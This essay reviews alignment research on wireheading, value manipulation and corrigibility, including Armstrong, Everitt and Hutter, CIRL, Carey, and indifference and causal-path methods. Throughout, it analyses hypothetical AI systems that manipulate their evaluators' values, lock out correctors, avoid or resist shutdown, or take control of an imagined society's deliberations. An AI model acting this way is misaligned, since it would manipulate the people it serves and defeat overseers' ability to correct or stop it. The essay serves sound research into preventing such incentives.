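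So it seems that a capable agent will steer people towards values that are easy to satisfy. If the bridge machine's score is the grader's verdict after the plan has run, persuading her still scores 8 and building still scores 6. Demski and Garrabrant give a more drastic example, a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Keeping everyone supplied would be much less work than giving them everything they cared about before.

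An agent could know exactly what people value today and still hand out the drug, if its goal is to satisfy whatever they value tomorrow. The second premise, uncertainty, matters mainly because it forces designers to define the goal by reference to people instead of writing it down. The argument also needs "whatever people value" to mean the values people hold after the agent has influenced them.

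### Wanting what someone else wants

Philosophers distinguish desires *de dicto*, which aim at something under a description, from desires *de re*, which aim at a particular thing. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, uses the distinction to define an aligned AI as one that is trying, de dicto, to do what its operator wants. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, but she prefers oranges. He is trying to do what she wants in the de dicto sense but not in the de re sense, because he is trying to buy apples and she doesn't want apples. He therefore counts as aligned under Christiano's definition, despite his mistake.

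An assistant like this has a reason to learn. He decides whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how sure he already is, and how annoying the question would be. If she tells him she prefers oranges, she has helped him do what he was trying to do.

A machine built only to make a footbridge has no reason to listen to an engineer who brings news of a changed order, and it may lock the engineer out. Aiming at "whatever people value" is therefore not always the error that the comparison with quotation suggests. Designers who don't know exactly what people value probably need an agent with that aim.

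### Rigid and non-rigid descriptions

The incentive to change people arises because some descriptions pick out different things in different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the example of "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky". This describes Hesperus, the planet Venus, in the actual world, but it describes Mars in some other possible worlds. The name "Hesperus" is a rigid designator, meaning that it refers to the same planet whichever world we are talking about.

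The phrase "what the grader values" works like the description. It refers to bridges if the machine leaves the grader alone, but to planks if the machine persuades her to value those instead. A machine with this goal can improve its score by choosing a future in which the phrase refers to something easier to provide.

"What the grader actually values today" refers to the same thing in every future the machine considers. The machine may not know what she values, so it still has a reason to ask her. But it can't change the answer, just as launching a brighter object tonight can't change which object was brightest in last night's sky. At least for today's values, a goal can therefore be open to correction without being open to manipulation.

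Suppose the grader wants a real bridge today, and would still want one if she thought about it for as long as she liked. The machine's scores then depend on its goal as follows:

| The machine's goal | Build | Make her want a plank | Does it learn from correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A footbridge | 6 | −2 | No |
| What she values today | 6 | −2 | Yes, about today's values |
| What she will value when the work is done | 6 | 8 | Yes, but it can also change the right answer |
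| What she would value on ideal reflection | 6 | −2 | Yes, if her words are evidence of it |

The machine gains from persuading her only if its goal is tied to her later values. If its goal is tied to today's values, it even has a mild reason not to persuade her, because if it changes her mind tonight, what she says tomorrow will be poor evidence of what she wanted today.

### Scoring a life by its beginning or its end

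Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn these readings into objectives that an agent could maximise. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If xₜ is what happens at step t, and R(xₜ; θ) is how a person in state θ would rate it, the agent might add up any of these over all the steps:

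- R(xₜ; θₜ), the rating by the person as they are at that step (real-time reward);
- R(xₜ; θ_H), the rating by the person as they are at the end (final reward);
- R(xₜ; θ₀), the rating by the person as they were at the start (initial reward).

Everitt and Hutter changed a subscript in the same way to make an agent score the future with its current reward function. Here, though, a person's values change rather than the machine's reward function.

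In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would currently rate being shown them at −100, but once converted he would rate it at 100. A system that maximises real-time reward loses 100 the first time and gains 100 each time after that, for a total of 800 over ten showings. If there are more than two steps, it does best by showing him conspiracy theories at every step. A system that maximises final reward has reason to show them even once, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion, while one that maximises initial reward doesn't show them at all.

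Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the objectives that reward converting Bob. Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen are close to maximising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to maximising final reward, since people rate a reply after reading it, when flattery or a hidden flaw may already have affected their judgement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are rough, because real systems don't have access to anyone's θ.

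Making the system short-sighted only partly helps. A system that looks one step ahead and maximises real-time reward counts only Bob's first −100 and leaves him alone. But clickbait gets its clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even when a system that plans further ahead might not.

### The price of fixing the goal

Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow loses interest, it will try to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences every few months might not solve this, because he might ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

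Lock-in does not have to stop people from changing their minds about facts. Suppose the grader learns that the bridge's foundations would destroy a spawning ground, and objects. If she already cared about fish when the machine fixed its goal, the machine should take her objection into account, because the new information helps it serve the values it locked in. It would disregard her objection only if she came to care about fish later. In practice the two cases may be hard to tell apart, and θ covers both.

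Holding the goal fixed also doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, though he would then rate each step of his life at −10. The change in his values is a side effect of giving him the life he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from the change itself.

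A machine with a fixed goal can also have a reason to stop people's values from changing. Suppose the grader would be content today with any bridge, but tomorrow a lorry driver will convince her that only a road bridge will do. By her values today, a road bridge is no better than a cheaper footbridge. If the machine will have to build what she asks for, it therefore has the same reason to keep the driver away as it had to lock out the engineer. *The Pointers Problem* raises this worry about an AI tied to its user's values at the moment of activation. The AI might manipulate the user's later self, or prevent that self from switching it off, though if it works correctly it will do so only where the earlier self would have approved.

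Demski also considers an AI that always serves the person as they are at that moment. Its goal changes as the person changes, so it could build a footbridge on Monday and demolish it on Tuesday. He accepts this, since nobody can be fully aligned with a person who isn't aligned with themselves. But on Monday the AI judges its plans by Monday's values. Whether it lets the lorry driver through depends on whether it accounts for Tuesday's change of goal when it plans.

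### What people would value on reflection

If people's current values are too rigid a goal and their future values are too easy to manipulate, the goal could be what people would value after thinking carefully. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009) defines values in roughly this way, as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For AI, Yudkowsky proposes the goal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they were somewhat smarter, knew more, and had grown up longer together.

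On this reading, persuading the grader does not change the goal if the imagined reflection starts from the person she was before the machine spoke to her. If it starts from the person she is afterward, the machine again has an incentive to change her values, because someone who has taken Demski and Garrabrant's drug might reflect very carefully and conclude that she wants more of it. Lewis lists "who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises, and for an AI the answer must specify which people count and at what point in time.

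Someone must also decide what counts as ideal. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of target a privileged reward. They point out that choosing one means taking a moral stand, and that pursuing it can still push people away from those values, as with Derek and his poetry. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* whether reflection has a definite result. A person with unlimited time to think might go mad. An AI that served the result of such reflection might also not accept correction from people who haven't finished reflecting.

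### A copy inside the ideal society

Demski devised a thought experiment in which an AI can influence the decisions of an imaginary society, even though the society has no real people for it to bribe or drug.

An AI has the goal of doing whatever an ideal society would decide is best. It can't simulate the whole society, so it has to estimate what the society would decide. The answer is fixed by the society's definition, but the AI is unsure of it, in the way that someone can know exactly how to calculate a distant digit of π and still not know what it is. The AI therefore gives an action a the score

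Σ_U P(U | a) · U(outcome of a),

where P(U | a) is the probability that the society would settle on the utility function U, given that the AI does a. Ordinarily a should make no difference to that probability, just as nothing anyone does can make a digit of π more likely to be 7.

Suppose the people in the ideal society work out that they are part of a thought experiment and that their purpose is to advise the real world. To advise it well, they build a simulation of it that contains an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that the copy can break out of the simulation and take control of the society's deliberations.

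The AI and its copy run the same program on the same inputs, so they do the same thing. If the AI is disposed to break out and take over when it can, so is the copy, and the copy then controls what the society decides. The AI can't causally change a mathematical fact, but its own choice is one of the steps in the calculation, so P(U | a) depends on a.

If the bridge machine were in this position, it could leave the society alone, build the bridge and score 6. Or it could follow a policy under which its copy makes the society decide that an empty river is worth 10. The real machine then does nothing and scores the full 10.

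Unlike the drug example, this case requires the machine to be uncertain about the society's decision. If it were already certain, P(U | a) would be the same for every action it considered, and it would have nothing to gain. This uncertainty makes Dewey's solution to the easy problem, in which the agent judges every plan with the function it has now, awkward to apply. The machine has its function now, but the function is too hard to calculate, so the machine must estimate its output, and the estimate can depend on what the machine decides to do. Demski thinks human judgement could be similarly hard to calculate, even for an AI that had learned every detail of a person's preferences.

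The scenario assumes a lot, including a society wise enough to define our values but unable to contain a program it built. Designers could stipulate that the society never simulates the AI. Demski would rather not have an AI's safety depend on assumptions about what people do, even imaginary people. In 2017 he suggested that the AI should ignore any influence it has over its estimate of its own goal. He also describes a related case where the goal is to follow the advice a person would give with help from many assistants like themselves. If the person and the assistants thought about the AI in enough detail, it might learn to influence the advice.

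### When manipulation is always possible

Tying the goal to present or past people works because an agent can't normally affect the present or the past. *The Pointers Problem* notes that time travel would remove that protection, since the agent could go back and make people easier to satisfy. A reader replied that this needn't matter if the agent reads people's values from its model of the present before it considers any action, and never revises them based on the action's effects. Demski doesn't expect designers to have to worry about time machines, but he uses them and the ideal society to pose what he calls the "very hard problem" of wireheading. This is the hard problem plus the assumption that manipulation will be possible whatever we do.

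Demski and Garrabrant summarise the pattern as "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They want a stable pointer, a way of referring to people's values that doesn't give the agent a reason to tamper with whatever holds them. In the very hard problem, designers can't get one by moving the values somewhere safer, because by assumption nowhere is safe. They would need an agent that is able to manipulate people but has no reason to. Demski says there is probably no perfect solution, though he has a strong feeling that there should be an elegant one. The best proposal he had seen, which he thinks came from Armstrong, was to delete the manipulative causal paths from the agent's model before it makes a decision.

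That requires a way to tell which paths are manipulative. The bridge machine can hardly avoid affecting what the grader wants. If it truthfully tells her that a road bridge will cost twice as much as a footbridge, she may decide she wants the footbridge. Byrnes reviewed the proposals for distinguishing good advice from manipulation and concluded that none of them does so in a principled way.

One stopgap, from Max Harms, compares what a person values with what they would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Harms recognised that this treats a history lesson much like brainwashing. Byrnes objected that even telling people facts can change what they want, though he later said he may have overstated the problem. Carroll and colleagues studied a similar rule, which forbids an AI from changing how a person's judgements would have developed without it. In most of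 their examples, the only policy the rule allowed was to do nothing.

Byrnes is more sympathetic to an AI that supplies information but has no stake in what people end up wanting. He objects, though, that a good teacher does have a stake. To explain something new and counterintuitive, an AI has to notice where its listeners are confused and look for ways to clear up the confusion, and changing what people believe often changes what they want. Losing such a teacher may not matter much for the grader, who can probably understand a cost estimate without one. It matters more for Byrnes, who hopes that advanced AI will explain difficult truths about AI safety to people.

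Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't need a definition of manipulation. The AI may influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. This rules out converting Bob, since the sceptical Bob objects, but it also rules out much ordinary help. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who dreads swimming lessons and comes to love them, and most people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The two cases must differ in something the numbers don't include, such as how the change came about or whether the person would have agreed to being changed in that way.

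Byrnes suspects there may be no sound definition of manipulation. He thinks our idea of it depends on treating a person's free choices as having no earlier cause, and a manipulator as someone who interferes with those choices. The better an AI understands why people want what they want, the less use it will have for this idea. A commenter objected that any general intelligence has to work on many subgoals at once without letting one overwrite another, so some natural form of non-manipulation must exist. Byrnes replied that human minds don't divide into separate parts like this. Even if the commenter is right, the parts of a single mind share an overall goal, while an AI and the people it serves may not.

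People help one another without having settled these questions, which makes Carroll and colleagues cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could make similarly acceptable compromises. Byrnes, writing about future AI modelled on the brain rather than language models, is less reassured by the human example. He thinks people who become good at changing what others want mostly do it, and call it inspiration or leadership.

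## Removing the agent's influence over what it learns to value

Even without an agreed definition of manipulation, designers could try to build a machine that has nothing to gain from manipulating people. The bridge machine might still change the grader's mind, but it would have no reason to push her towards planks. Several frameworks aim for this, most of them by putting a mathematical condition on how an agent's actions may affect what it expects to learn about its goal.

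### Cake or death

An agent can influence what it learns to value without lying to anyone. It can choose whom to ask, ask people when they are tired, or word a question to get a particular answer. Armstrong called this motivated value selection in 2015 and illustrated it with an example from a sketch by comedian Eddie Izzard.

An agent is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths, and gives each a probability of 50%. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which it should value, and it will believe the answer.

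If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while baking a cake scores 0.5. If it asks, it will either bake a cake or cause three deaths, and it will then fully value whichever it does, so asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But an agent that scores both futures by its present, divided values counts the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so it never asks. The sandwich drone that never checked the address made the same mistake. Dewey's value learner avoids it by scoring each future with the values that go with that future.

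That kind of agent can still fail in another way. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If it stays silent, its values remain divided and the three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and silence 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 to hear an answer it already knew.

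The trouble is that this agent knows what it will come to believe but doesn't believe it yet. Probability theory rules that out for ordinary facts. For any claim h and any possible observation o,

P(h) = P(h | o) · P(o) + P(h | not o) · P(not o).

The right-hand side averages the probabilities the agent might hold after looking, and the average has to equal the probability it holds now. Armstrong asks the same of values. If C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function, then for every u and every action a,

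E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)),

where E stands for the average over what the agent might learn after taking the action. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. Asking can still move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, as long as the agent thinks the two answers equally likely. But an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must value only cake already, so it scores the three deaths at 0 whether it asks or not.

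The condition has a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. With divided values it will make three of the easy one, for 1.5. Now suppose that if it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard one is the right one. It will then make one of the hard thing, for a score of 1, so it would rather not ask. Yet asking leaves the probability of cake at 0.5, because the agent doesn't know whether cakes are the hard thing. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h:

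E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

If cakes are hard to make, asking would raise the probability of cake from 0.5 to 1, which would violate the stricter condition. Armstrong had no design for an agent that meets this condition, and wondered whether requiring it for every fact might be too strong to be useful.

### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) turns a version of Armstrong's condition into a restriction on what an agent may do. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. A person judges the state of the world, s, and issues a reward equal to the state's true utility, but the agent receives that reward through a channel it may have corrupted.

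The agent keeps two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will receive reward r in state s, with any tampering taken into account. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. From C(u) the agent can work out C(r | s), the probability that s is really worth r, by adding up the probabilities of all the functions that give s the value r. When it receives a reward r in state s, it discards every function that gives s some other value, which leaves it with the updated probabilities C(u | s, r). The value of an action a is then

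V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

summed over all states, rewards and utility functions.

This formula achieves nothing by itself. The functions that survive the update all give s the value r, so V(a) is just the expected reward, and the agent will tamper as readily as any reward maximiser. Everitt and Hutter add a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to and for every reward r,

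B(r | s) = C(r | s).

In other words, the rewards it expects to receive must match the rewards it thinks the state deserves.

Suppose the bridge machine gives a 10% chance to the idea that the company's values count a plank as a bridge. If it lays a plank and persuades the grader, it is practically certain of a reward of 10, but it thinks the plank has only a 10% chance of deserving one. The constraint forbids the plan. If it lays the plank and leaves her to judge freely, both probabilities are 10%, so it may do that, though the plank is worth only 1 before costs. (This treats persuasion as a fault in the channel between the true utility and the reward.)

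Everitt and Hutter prove that under the constraint the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The reward drops out of the agent's calculation because, once B and C match, its updated beliefs about u average out to the beliefs it started with. The agent can still learn. The paper compares this to checking a fridge for milk, where deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether there is milk, but seeing it should. The constraint excludes acts like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while looking.

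In their worked example, a chess program can reach a neutral position or lose. One candidate utility function has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing. The other has probability 1/3 and assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. Without the constraint, the program loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. The sensor reading then seems to prove that losing is good, so losing scores 1. With the constraint, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

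With this design, nobody has to list the forbidden tricks or read the agent's internal states to detect tampering, but the designers do need B and C to agree wherever the channel is honest. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from B in a few states known to be honest. In a toy test with ten candidate utility functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose to fix its sensor at the maximum. The constrained agent took only permitted actions, which under most settings were all honest.

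But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper leaves open how much B and C can differ before the proof stops being useful. The constraint can also fail to rule out a broken sensor. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 gives the same reading as a working one.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that keep learning their goal while pursuing it. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. They define two properties that such a process can have.

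A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment the agent is in, and never on what the agent does. If μ stands for a possible environment, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent learns its goal only by finding out which environment it is in.

A process is *unriggable* if no policy π changes what the agent can expect to learn. From any point in its history onwards, the average reward function

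Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

must be the same for every π. This is close to Armstrong's first condition on cake and death. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer.

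Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the child's choice of parent, rather than a fact about the world, can settle which career is right. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", banking is certainly right if the child asks the mother, and medicine is if the child asks the father.

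Armstrong and colleagues give another example to show that this can do damage. A coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The program swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap violates the stricter condition from the cake example, because if the coin is going to land heads, swapping changes which side the program wants to win.

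They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of environments has the same expected reward function after every history. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two processes have the same optimal behaviour. An agent that would swap its goals under one would also swap them under the other. An uninfluenceable process makes the goal depend entirely on facts about the world, but they can be the wrong facts.

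Riggable processes can lead to more obvious waste. In a small gridworld version of the career example, money lies above the agent and a stethoscope below it. The father is one square away, the mother is two squares away, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's opinion as correct. They compare an ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" learner, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

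| What the agent knows | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own lights | True score | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, and the answers are independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

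In the first case, the ordinary learner walks over to hear something it already knows, and loses reward under either reward function by doing so. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows the answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of every riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent gives up reward, with certainty, under all of them.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the company tells the machine to maximise the reward function that someone will write and leave in an envelope in an hour. The machine could then write that function itself. If the company instead tells it to maximise the function someone *would have* written had the company never switched it on, forging a note achieves nothing, because the forgery carries no information about what that person would have written.

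Removing this influence leaves the designers less flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must get a great deal right beforehand. They must also define terms like "asking" and "parent" for the machine, which raises the problem of reference again.

### A shared and fixed reward

The designers could avoid all this if the goal were a fixed fact from the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe value learning as a game between a human and a robot who always receive the same reward,

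R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, which never changes. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the human act.

In this game, persuading people can't change the machine's goal, so the machine gains nothing by doing it. The same was true when its goal was tied to what the grader values today. But this solves Demski's hard problem only by assumption, and it leaves open whose values count when people's values really do change.

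Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are mostly interested in how the two players cooperate. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative game, the human often does better by teaching the robot. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

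All of this learning depends on a model of how people choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from what the human did, and one that assumed perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best path. The robot did best when it assumed a level of rationality in between.

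If the model is wrong about people's mistakes, the robot reads the mistakes as preferences. This can also bring back the incentive to persuade. A machine might predict accurately that a talk about noisy lorries will make the grader choose a plank, and still treat her choice as free and rational. Its forecast and its interpretation would then be inconsistent, like B and C in Everitt and Hutter's design. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way of solving the game that also relaxes the assumption of rationality. A robot that uses it presumably still needs the right model of how the person departs from rationality.

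Perfect rationality wouldn't always be enough either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer from an action that suits more than one goal. Suppose the company is equally likely to want a road bridge specifically or any kind of bridge, and the site manager orders a road bridge. She would always order one in the first case, and half the time in the second. The probability that the company specifically wants a road bridge therefore rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, and greater rationality on her part can't raise it further after that one order. She can do better by choosing an action that is meant to be informative, if the robot knows she is choosing this way.

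### When the agent knows enough to stop listening

A machine that is unsure of θ has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misjudged what they want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this reason may not last.

Suppose the bridge machine gives equal probability to a footbridge and a road bridge, and the staff, who know which is right, come to switch it off. It could keep running and build a compromise, worth 5 in either case. Or it could let them switch it off and build the right bridge themselves, less well than it could, for a value of 7. It lets them, because knowing which bridge to build adds more value than its greater skill does. But if it can avoid being switched off, watch the staff until it knows which bridge they want, and then build that one well for a value of 9, it will do that instead.

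The machine has a reason to defer to people only because it believes they act on the right answer. If they do, it can learn that answer by watching them, so convincing it that it can't would also remove its reason to defer.

If the machine finds out what the company wants, the company also gets the 9, and it's hard to see what the company has lost. The objection matters when the machine has learned all it can and is still wrong. Arbital points out that such a machine behaves like one with a fixed, mistaken utility function, and that it may resist correction from the start if it can foresee where its learning will end. Arbital suggests that a solution might need an agent that expects its reasoning about its goal to go wrong, however careful it is. Nobody seems to know how to build one, because an agent that sees evidence of a mistake normally corrects it and then trusts the result.

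*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can produce this situation. In the paper's game, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop when the human tells it to. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 across all cases, while the most she can gain in any case is 2.

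If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order, she can secure an average of 0.9, but only as long as the machine can't find a way around the button. Carey notes that the theorems guaranteeing deference assume the designers gave the machine the right prior and the right set of possible reward functions, whereas a shutdown button is there in case they didn't.

### Indifference

Designers could also remove the machine's reason to resist correction without making it want correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a family of methods for this. Some make an agent act as though a certain event could never happen. Others let it switch from one reward function to another as though it hadn't expected the change.

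Armstrong had given a formula for the second kind in 2015. When an agent with utility function u receives a signal to adopt v, its utility becomes

v − E(v | it changes) + E(u | it doesn't change),

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The agent pays back what it expects to gain from having v, and receives what it would have expected had it kept u.

The engineer comes at night to correct the bridge machine's goal. The machine expects 6 from a footbridge under the old function and 2 from a road bridge under the new one. If it lets the engineer in, it expects 2 − 2 + 6 = 6, the same as under the old function, so it has no reason to give up 1 for a lock. Once its goal has changed, the added constants (−2 and +6) are the same for every plan, so it builds the best road bridge it can.

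This machine acts like the earlier one, which planned as though its function would never change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls that approach ignorance, and reports Armstrong's result that ignorance and indifference are in a certain sense equivalent. The two also share faults. Armstrong concedes that his agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that changes its values, so it might dismantle a shutdown switch for its materials or build helpers without one.

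The details of the compensation matter too. Carey considers a machine that receives, for shutting down, whatever it would have expected to get from that point on. It lets people switch it off if avoiding the shutdown button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if doing so would leave it slightly better off. He shows that a trivial difference can determine which it does, and doubts that designers can count on that difference favoring shutdown.

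### Cutting the causal path

More recent methods leave the agent's reward alone and change the model it plans with. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives an agent one model for learning about the world and another for planning, and edits the planning model so that the agent gains nothing from influencing chosen parts of it. Such an edit always exists, because deleting the whole reward would work, but that would make the agent useless. The difficulty is removing no more than necessary.

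To decide which of an agent's influences to remove, designers need to know what the agent has an incentive to control. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if its choice would matter if it could influence that thing "independently of how D influences other aspects of the environment", where D is the decision. The bridge machine has such an incentive over the grader's wishes if those wishes will determine its score.

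*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removes the incentive by counting only the effects that travel along approved causal paths. It compares each action a with a baseline action ā, such as doing nothing. For the bridge machine, let X(a) be the state of the river after a, and W(a) the grader's wishes after a. Instead of the expected value of U(X(a), W(a)), the machine maximises that of

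U(X(a), W(ā)).

The agent predicts the state the river would be in after its action, but judges that state by what the grader would have wanted if the agent had done nothing. She would have wanted a bridge, so laying a plank and persuading her scores 0 − 2 = −2, and building a bridge scores 6.

*The Pointers Problem* and *Value learners & wireheading* discuss much the same idea. The second proposes testing any design by asking whether the AI would press a magic button that rewrote people's brains. A value learner passes if its planning model leaves out the ways its actions could affect what people teach it. The post calls this "a sort of weird doublethink", but adds that it somewhat resembles how people reason about moral information.

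Demski noticed that the same move looks like causal decision theory, on which an agent judges an action only by what it would cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, also counts what the action would be evidence of. The machine with a copy inside an ideal society weighed each candidate utility function by P(U | a), so its own choice was evidence of what the society would decide. If it uses P(U) for every action instead, it has nothing to gain through its copy. Demski related this to the idea that an agent should change its beliefs when they don't match the world, and change the world when it doesn't match its goals. An agent that manipulates the source of its goals changes its goals instead of the world. He warned that this picture was too clean and probably wrong somewhere.

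In *The Pointers Problem*, he later raised two objections to cutting causal paths. One is that the result depends heavily on the agent's prior. Suppose people are so easily led that they will value whatever the agent suggests. Once the agent ignores its influence, it takes "human values" to be a mixture of everything it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it thought each suggestion was. If the bridge machine had thought it was 60% likely to recommend planks and 40% likely to recommend bridges, a plank would score 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and a bridge 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0.

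The same thing can happen with the ideal society. If the machine starts out 90% sure that its copy will take over and declare an empty river worth 10, then P(U) already favours an empty river, and the machine has no reason to build. Causal decision theory stops the machine from shifting those odds but doesn't make them sensible.

Using a baseline action avoids the mixture, because the machine then uses the wishes people would have had if it had done nothing. But someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice can determine the machine's goal. In the career gridworld, the counterfactual learner obeyed the mother only because its default policy was to walk east.

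Demski also objects that plans made with a false model may fail. Suppose an AI must not manipulate Sally, who created it, so its planning model treats her as immune to influence. Ben is in the same room and hears everything she hears. The two are equally easy to persuade, but the AI plans as though only Ben will react. It might give a speech to convince Ben that the bridge is pointless, so that he sells his land cheaply, while counting on Sally to keep paying for the work. But the speech would convince Sally too, and she would stop paying.

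The AI would avoid this problem if it predicted Sally's reactions accurately and ignored its influence on her only when using her wishes to score outcomes. It would foresee that the speech would turn her against the bridge, but would still score the result by what she wanted before. However, it would have a reason to influence her whenever her money or cooperation was useful. If she began to doubt the project for good reasons of her own, it would gain by talking her out of her doubts.

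## Using present human judgement to evaluate plans

The grader could also judge the machine's plans herself, before it carries them out. Suppose the machine describes the plank plan to her, in which it lays a plank across the river and then talks to her about noisy lorries until she calls the plank a bridge. She hasn't heard the talk yet and still wants a bridge, so she thinks the result would be worth 0. The plan scores 0 − 2 = −2, compared with 6 for building a bridge.

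In 2014, Christiano proposed agents that work this way and called them approval-directed. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It doesn't make plans to win her approval later. As *Stable Pointers to Value II* points out, it refuses to manipulate the overseer because it relies on her present judgement, much as an observation-utility agent refuses to rewrite its utility function. Demski therefore sees approval direction as a way around the hard problem of wireheading.

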